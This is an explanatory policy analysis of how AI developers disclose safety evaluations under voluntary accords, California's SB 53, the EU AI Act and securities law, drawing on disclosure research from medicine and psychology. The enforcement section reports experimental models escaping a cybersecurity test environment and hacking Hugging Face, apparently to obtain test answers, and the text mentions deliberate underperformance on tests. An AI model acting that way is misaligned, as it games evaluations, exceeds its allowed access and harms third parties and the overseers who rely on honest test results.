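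Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves some questions open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Wheeler's objection matters more for interpreting test results, because a company that chooses what the auditor examines can direct the audit away from its weakest point and still report truthfully that an independent auditor found its controls effective.

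The signatories disagree with the White House about how much the accord has achieved. Zuckerberg and Amodei called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If Congress agrees with Sacks, the accord could delay a law that might have been based on it.

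### Independence without a definition

The Seoul commitments and the accord use the word "independent" for outside evaluators, and the 2023 commitments use it for outside experts. None of them defines the word or mentions money. A developer could keep all three sets of promises without disclosing that it pays its evaluator, shares a business with it and owns the benchmark the evaluator uses.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also criticises the accord for not saying who is qualified to assess a company's controls, what independence requires or how to deal with conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls, later examines them within a narrow scope, and issues a favourable report. Customers might take the report for an endorsement of the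 whole system.

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods and independent checks on the quality of their work. Assessors would disclose their commercial relationships with a developer before starting, and state in their reports what they had left out. The article discloses that her firm, Schellman, sells accredited assessments of this kind and could gain business from such rules. Stricter accreditation could also favour established audit firms over small research groups that know more about AI. But financial auditors have worked under independence rules for decades, so there were plenty of existing rules on which to base the accord.

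The frameworks rarely address conflicts of interest either. Anthropic's February 2026 policy is an exception. It says outside reviewers of its risk reports should be free of major conflicts of interest, but doesn't say what makes a conflict major. Anthropic could name Accenture as its independent auditor under the accord without further explanation, but its own policy would require it to explain why Accenture's business selling Claude was not a major conflict before asking the firm to review a risk report.

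## What does the law require developers to disclose?

Some of the companies' voluntary promises have become legal duties. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that break them. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws mostly address severe risks, so a developer that exaggerates a coding or mathematics score faces more legal risk under consumer protection and securities law.

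### California: who must publish, and what

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) classifies developers by their revenue and the computing power they use to train models. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Wan and colleagues found that training compute is one of the subjects on which companies disclose least, so outsiders can't always tell which models the law covers.

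Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer can put all this in a system card.

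The deadline would have settled the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose model card came out three weeks after the model became available to the public. Under the law, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google might have argued that its "experimental" release was for evaluation, but that would be hard to defend when anyone could use the model.

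The law sets a strict deadline but requires little detail. A large developer could probably comply by adding something like this to the basic facts: "We assessed the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under our framework. It reached none of our thresholds. One outside organisation tested it for cyber risk. Our safety committee reviewed the results before release." A reader would not learn how many questions the tests included, how much effort went into eliciting the model's capabilities, how well humans did on the same tests, or what score would have changed the decision. The law also doesn't require developers to describe the limits of their evidence.

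The clause on third-party evaluators requires the developer to state the extent of their involvement, but not to name them, describe their access, publish their findings or disclose who paid them. The developer can also report that no outsider took part. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature dropped that requirement from the final text.

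### The developer writes its own rules

SB 53 makes a large developer's safety framework legally binding. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from internal use. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and a justification.

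A company can be fined for breaking its framework, so it has a reason to promise little in it. Anthropic has a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, called the compliance framework weaker and said it has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Dario Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility, and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. A company can sincerely want flexibility in a fast-changing field, but keeping separate documents may leave California unable to enforce its most demanding promises.

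### Redactions and misleading statements

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, which means the attorney general could seek it in an investigation.

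The law's redaction rule is weaker than the redaction statements that METR and SecureBio publish, because the developer doesn't have to say whether its conclusion depends on the redacted material. The rule is also easy to avoid. The law requires only summaries, so a company can leave out an awkward detail without redacting anything.

The bans on misleading statements may matter more. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. This ban doesn't cover claims about ordinary benchmarks unless they bear on catastrophic risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that tested its model badly but honestly might therefore avoid liability, while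 one that hid a failed test probably would not.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This covers models like Anthropic's Model 2, about which companies often publish nothing. But the summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

### Whom an employee may tell

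SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it.

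This section protects qualifying employees who report a concern to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It would not protect an employee who took the same concern to METR or a newspaper, so it would be little help in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the group of people who qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees.

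### Enforcement in California so far

Only the attorney general can seek penalties for violations of SB 53's disclosure rules, up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must publish a transparency report but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation of a breach. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cyber risk, which seemed to trigger that requirement. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act independently for long periods, and that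 this one had not shown that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of that ability, only proxies.

OpenAI may have interpreted its framework correctly, but it gave that interpretation in the safety report for the model in question. It could have avoided most of the dispute by amending the framework before the release. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

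In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply. In most cases, the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. California's first lawsuit over the safety of OpenAI's tests relies on older laws. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

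Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

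One allegation is about selective disclosure. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the others may have been trivial, and SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to publish most of them. But anyone relying on the public incidents would have underestimated the frequency of such incidents by a factor of about three.

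OpenAI said the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, any profits from the alleged violations, and an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties for two defendants would total $400,000, but they could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement to each user. Given OpenAI's size, the order could affect it more than the financial penalties.

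### Trusting companies and verifying their claims

SB 53 follows what *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November study of the law's implementation led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports this approach. It argues that a law that produces evidence is a good first step, because rules written too early could lock in bad policy and waiting leaves the public exposed.

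The study also finds that California will need a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. The state must still decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The study discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' confidential reports.

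Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in the law's first year support this criticism. The two known allegations came from a small watchdog that compared public documents, and OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers won't be able to use it to check a particular company.

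### Europe: a detailed report for the regulator

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including the results of their tests, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also give businesses that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The only document every such developer must publish is a summary of the training data. Some open models are exempt from the other documentation duties.

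The Act places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, conduct adversarial testing, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Their documentation must describe the criteria and metrics used in each evaluation, and the method for identifying limitations.

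The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Its chapter on safety and security requires a Model Report, which the developer must give the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The report has to contain much of what STREAM asks for:

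- how the developer ran and scored each evaluation, and how it elicited the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with human baselines, where these exist, and with other versions of the model
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, with its safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

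The random samples are especially useful because they prevent a developer from showing the regulator only the easiest questions. The last item would answer Zvi Mowshowitz's question about what result would have put a model over the threshold.

Testers must also try as hard as a realistic attacker would and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, which is twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1.

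Developers must have independent outside evaluators test a model with systemic risk unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer must explain why it chose its evaluators, or why it used none, and include any available reports from them. Under the code, evaluators should not depend financially on the developer, and the developer should not control their conclusions. This defines independence much more clearly than the White House accord does, although people could still disagree about whether Accenture depends financially on Anthropic.

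Signatories have to publish almost none of this detail. They must publish a summary of the Model Report only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary describes the results and safeguards only at a high level. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also contrasts Europe's reports to regulators with California's public ones. An independent researcher with only the summary probably could not discover that a safety claim rests on a weak test, though a skilled official in Brussels could.

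Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the code's signatories by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Signing is voluntary, but the Act still applies to Meta, which must show by other means that it complies. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on their 2025 index than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies, so the difference isn't evidence that the code has improved the reporting of evaluations.

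The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, mainly the rules on high-risk uses of AI, but it did not propose changing the enforcement date for general-purpose models. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company for supplying misleading information.

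### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was originally rather different from California's law. It applied to models that had passed the 10²⁶ threshold and cost over $100 million in computing power to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes much of its text from SB 53 and, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, defines large developers by revenue.

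Readers of system cards will therefore see much the same published framework and model report in both states. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The more important difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and the department has broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to questioning companies about confidential records.

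Illinois has enacted a third law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), in which John Bailey compares the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to fix a list of benchmarks in law, but a weaker reason not to require a confidence interval or the name of whoever paid for a test, since such requirements don't go out of date when models improve.

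### Could federal law override the states?

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal a state law by itself, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it.

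Federal proposals differ on who would test models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. The government would then have its own results and would not have to rely on the developer's.

Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the proposed FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin objected that it also seemed to set a very high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

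A single national standard would spare developers from preparing slightly different documents for each state. But if a federal law replaced SB 53 with reports to a government agency, the public could lose the model reports it now gets. If the law also blocked claims under general consumer law, California could not bring another case like the one against OpenAI.

### What a company must tell investors

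A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Anthropic filed one in October 2026 and amended it in November. The law sets no format for reporting AI evaluations, but the filing must include the material facts that make the investment risky and any others needed to keep its statements from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

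Anthropic disclosed in the amended filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, but it didn't disclose how much acceleration it expects. Outsiders can't tell whether it changed its August position because of newer evidence, METR's November assessment or its lawyers' advice.

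Liability for a registration statement is much stricter than for a system card. Once the registration takes effect, investors who buy the shares can sue over a material misstatement or omission under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. They don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them, and usually don't have to show that they read the document. The company has very few defences. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

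A system card isn't part of the registration statement unless the company includes it. An investor could still sue over a system card under Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, but would have to prove that the company misled investors knowingly or recklessly and that this caused a loss. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and a statement made reasonably and in good faith is lawful.

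Securities claims can also be much larger than penalties under SB 53. Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $100 and the price falls by $10 because the company had misstated a safety result. The buyers could claim up to $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. But the money would go to shareholders, not to people harmed by the model.

The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. If a company wrote the same in its S-1 while privately estimating the speedup at just under 2x, investors could argue that it had to disclose how close to 2x the estimate was and how uncertain. Forecasts in an initial public offering also get less protection than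 usual, because the statutory safe harbour for forward-looking statements doesn't cover them.

These rules also apply to benchmark scores that are important enough to affect the share price. But the rules protect investors' money, and a fact can matter a great deal to public safety without affecting the share price. Companies also protect themselves by listing many things that might go wrong, which can make it hard to notice that one of them has already happened.

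### The gaps in each regime

The table shows what each regime requires on the points that matter most for judging an evaluation. New York's requirements apply from January 2027.

| Regime | Test methods | Limits of the evidence | Outside evaluation | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, public report | Summary of risk assessments and results | No specific duty | Extent of evaluators' involvement, which may be none | No duty |
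| New York, public report | Largely as in California | No specific duty | Largely as in California | No duty to declare evaluators' interests |
| EU Act and code, report to the AI Office | Tests, scoring, elicitation, baselines and random samples | How the developer identifies limitations, and what would undermine its conclusion | Normally required, with available reports attached | Evaluators must be independent, and the developer explains its choice |
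| EU code, public summary | High-level results, where publication is necessary | No specific duty | No specific duty | No duty |
| US securities law, share offering | No set content | Whatever investors need so that material statements don't mislead | Not required | Substantial interests of experts named in the filing |

The rule behind the entry on named experts could be a model for the other regimes. If a registration statement names an expert as having prepared or certified part of it, the company must disclose any substantial interest the expert has in the company, and interests above $50,000 can count as substantial. The expert must consent in writing and can be liable for errors in that part. These rules were designed for people such as accountants and engineers. They would apply to an AI evaluator only if the company named it as an expert, and a company can avoid that by describing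 the evaluation in its own words.

New York may be able to close some of the gaps without new legislation. If the Department of Financial Services used its rule-making power to require each report to state the number of test items, the elicitation budget and who paid the evaluator, developers would probably publish the same document everywhere. They would gain very little by writing a less informative version for the other states.

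## Does disclosure reduce bias or improve conduct?

Laws and voluntary promises on AI testing rest on the assumption that publishing information changes behaviour. Readers might discount a biased result, or developers might test more carefully because they expect someone to check. There is a little evidence for both effects in AI, but most of the good studies come from medicine and psychology.

### What the Transparency Index changed

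The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 to 58 between October 2023 and May 2024. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, report that each developer disclosed information on an average of 16.6 indicators that had not been public before. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), a later version of the same paper, reports that this information added 14.2 points to the average score. That is roughly two-thirds of the rise.

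The Index almost certainly prompted most of these disclosures, because companies made them in reports written for it or in documents they updated during the process. Whether the public ranking put pressure on anyone is less clear. The eight developers with a score from 2023 ended up only about a point ahead of the six newcomers, and the gap should have been larger if embarrassment over a low score had been the main cause. The comparison is weak because the newcomers had volunteered and could read the 2023 criteria, but it suggests that asking companies directly mattered more than ranking them.

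An older case is better evidence that public criticism works. In 2017, researchers tested face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found that accuracy differed greatly between demographic groups. A year later, as Bommasani and colleagues recount, a second audit found that all three had narrowed the gaps considerably. It also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found gaps as large as the original three had in 2017. General progress in the industry can't easily explain that pattern. But the pressure came from outsiders' test results, not from the companies' own disclosures.

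Much of the information that the Index prompted developers to disclose in 2024 was easy to disclose. The largest group of the 233 new items concerned the people who label training data, and several companies simply stated that they used no outside labelers. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. Twelve of the 14 developers described their model's risks, but only five had evaluated their model for unintentional harm and only four for deliberate misuse.

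By 2025, the six companies in all three editions had kept an average of about seven of the 18 points they had gained, though the questions had changed. Disclosure is voluntary, and Wan and colleagues note that AI21 Labs no longer disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions it had reported in 2024, although it still scored far higher in 2025 than in 2023.

### Errors that outsiders have caught

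Published detail has sometimes led to corrections. Arena changed its rules on unreleased models after Meta's Llama 4 entry and the study by Singh and colleagues. In response to criticism of the FrontierMath contract, Epoch AI promised to disclose funding earlier. Google's report had given an impression of modest progress, which Reed and colleagues corrected by comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts, although Google doesn't appear to have changed its conclusion.

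In several other cases, the outsiders had access to more than the published document. METR saw private drafts of Anthropic's sabotage report, and Anthropic revised the text in response to its objections. In October 2025 METR also published its recommendations on how OpenAI had tested the dangers of its open-weight gpt-oss models, and described how OpenAI followed up. These cases are better evidence for giving reviewers access than for publishing documents.

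The corrections changed tests, rules and wording, but none led a company to cancel a release. They provide little evidence of how often disclosure works, because nobody has counted the errors that readers missed.

### Industry funding in medicine

Medicine has much more evidence on whether a financial stake affects results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research, combined 75 papers comparing manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and devices with other such studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

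Manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). For example, if half of the other studies found that the product worked, about 64% of the manufacturers' studies would. Manufacturers' studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, though Cochrane rated this evidence as low quality. The data on harms were too sparse to show whether the two groups differed.

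Some of this gap may be innocent, since companies have good reason to fund trials of products they expect to succeed. Obviously sloppy work does not explain the gap, because manufacturers' studies did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias and better on blinding (keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). The University of Sydney (2017), whose researchers helped produce the review, explained that sponsors can influence a result in ways these checks miss, including how they frame the question and design the study. For example, a company could compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's.

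AI developers can bias results in the same way, by choosing a benchmark that favors their model or testing a rival's model with weaker settings. A report could meet every STREAM criterion and still be biased. Cochrane also found that conclusions matched results less often in manufacturers' studies, so readers of a system card should check whether its summary follows from the scores.

The size of the medical effect doesn't carry over to AI. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) combined medical reviews and found that funding made a much smaller difference in randomised trials than in observational studies, where researchers have more freedom in their analysis. In observational studies, the odds of a significant result were 22.4 times higher with industry funding. AI testers also have a lot of freedom, because they choose the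 prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts. This freedom is a reason to expect a larger bias than in drug trials, but there appears to be no comparable estimate for AI.

Researchers could measure the bias in medicine only because most trial reports declare who funded the trial. This is a strong argument for the same declarations in AI, even if no reader changes their mind after seeing one.

### How readers respond to a conflict

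Barrios and colleagues also ran a randomised survey of economists and the American public. Participants read a research finding, rated how much they believed it, and then learned about a possible conflict of interest. On average, learning this reduced their trust by 28%. The amount made little difference, as trust fell by 37% for a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44% for $1 million.

Control over publication affected trust more. Trust fell by 52% when a company that supplied the data kept the right to review the results, and rose by 12% when it gave up that right. Judging by these figures, Anthropic probably made METR's review of its August 2026 misalignment argument less convincing by keeping a veto, even though it removed nothing. However, the survey measured stated trust in short descriptions of economics papers. A reader who applies the same discount to every study with a conflict of interest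 will also trust the ones done honestly too little.

People who depend on an adviser may not respond to disclosure at all. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment at the Cleveland Clinic with about 1,900 patients, some of whom received a letter before their appointment about their doctor's financial ties to industry. Afterwards, 57% of those patients knew about the ties, but they trusted the doctor and the hospital as much as other patients did, and missed or cancelled no more appointments. Looking for another doctor is hard when you are ill. A business that has built its products on one AI model may also find it hard to switch, while one that is still comparing suppliers can act on what it reads.

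### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* using jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate estimates, as did advisers without a conflict of interest. Advisers with a conflict earned more if the estimate was too high. In one condition, a bold note under the advice disclosed that incentive.

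Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the fullest account of the experiment, which involved 147 students and six jars worth $18.16 on average.

| Condition | Adviser's suggestion | Excess over adviser's private estimate | Estimator's average error | Estimator's pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | $16.48 | $0.82 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| Undisclosed conflict | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
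| Disclosed conflict | $24.16 | $7.10 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about their conflict of interest. With disclosure, estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, while the advice itself was $4 higher. Their average estimate with disclosure was $18.14, almost exactly right, but individual estimates were more scattered and therefore less accurate. Estimators knew the advice was biased but not by how much. They also earned less with disclosure, though the difference was just short of statistical significance.

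Students tended to undervalue the jars, so an inflated suggestion could bring an estimator closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people, used real house prices to avoid this problem. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 when the conflict was secret and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports this work. A 2019 replication by Sunita Sah again found that disclosure led to more biased advice, but it found little or no effect on the estimates people made after receiving the advice.

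One explanation is that people feel free to mislead once they have given a warning. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes a follow-up in which participants judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. Support was weaker for the idea that advisers exaggerate to make up for how much they expect recipients to discount their advice, because some advisers became more restrained instead.

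A developer that writes "these are our own tests" on page one might likewise feel less obliged to correct a flattering comparison on page 90. But the experiments used strangers who could not check each other's work, whereas a developer publishes for the same readers year after year, and some of them can run its public benchmarks themselves. Concern for its reputation may still not be enough to keep a developer honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse.

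### When disclosure helps

Disclosure had better results when advisers could refuse the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, had advisers help people estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. When advisers could not avoid a conflict, disclosure again made their advice worse. It was too high by an average of 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without. In the next experiment, advisers could choose between a payment for accuracy and a possibly larger one for a high estimate. Of those who had to disclose their choice, 33% chose the payment for a high estimate, compared with 63% of those who didn't have to. Disclosure also raised the share of people who ended up with an accurate estimate from 14% to 35%.

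An AI developer can't avoid having a stake in its own model, so declaring that stake is unlikely to make it test more honestly. An outside evaluator, however, can refuse payment, shares or a sales partnership, and is more likely to do so if it knows beforehand that it will have to disclose them. Evaluators should therefore agree to the disclosure rules before they sign a contract.

The effect of disclosure also depends on professional norms. Sah found that disclosure improved advice where the profession put clients first and worsened it where the norm was to make money. AI evaluation is a young field whose members include non-profits, consulting firms and the developers themselves, so the same disclosure rule could affect them differently.

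Some findings apply mainly to advice given face to face. In one experiment, a man on a ferry offered passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. When he recommended the lottery, 20% chose it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they did, 42% chose it. They trusted him less but didn't want to insult him or cost him the bonus. In a related experiment, compliance with bad advice was 84% when the adviser disclosed the conflict and 52% when a third party did. Someone reading a system card alone feels little of this pressure, but a hospital manager meeting with a salesperson might feel it.

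Cain and Banker (2020) caution in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many experiments with encouraging results make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Bias in medicine is often unintentional, and the same is probably true of much AI testing, for example when a team stops looking for a dangerous ability slightly too early.

### What trial registration achieved

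Registration targets selective reporting directly. Before a medical trial starts, the researchers record its primary outcome (the main measure they will use to judge the treatment) in a public database. Anyone can later check whether the outcome they report matches the one they registered.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later, after registration had become available. Registration may explain only part of this fall. Earlier researchers may have picked the outcomes that looked best, but other things also changed over the same period, including the standard care that new treatments had to improve on.

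Many researchers still don't follow their registered plans. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a review of 27 studies, found that the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in a median of 31% of trials. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* examined 559 published trials. Four were unregistered, 92 were registered only after they had finished, and 74 had no clear primary outcome on record. Another 130 changed the outcome, most often by omitting it or no longer labelling it as primary. The remaining 259 trials, or 46%, registered a clear outcome in advance and kept to it.

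Some changes aren't meant to make the treatment look better. In one study of surgical trials, summarised in *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports*, 28% of the discrepancies favoured a statistically significant result. Researchers may have good reasons for the rest, but they often don't disclose the change, as *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) points out.

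Registering a trial doesn't remove the sponsor's influence over what it tests. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 90% of the trials with a public protocol and 84% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures may be inflated because the paper covers only highly cited trials, and favourable results may attract more citations.

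AI developers could copy trial registration by naming their tests in advance. But a drug trial has one or two primary outcomes and takes years, while a developer may run hundreds of tests on a model that changes every week. An AI registry would have to focus on the few tests that decide a release. It would also need someone assigned to compare the plan with the report, since medicine's experience shows that a public record doesn't ensure that researchers follow their plans. Registration also took time to spread in medicine, where the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015, according to *Registration of published randomized trials*.

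### Objections to relying on disclosure

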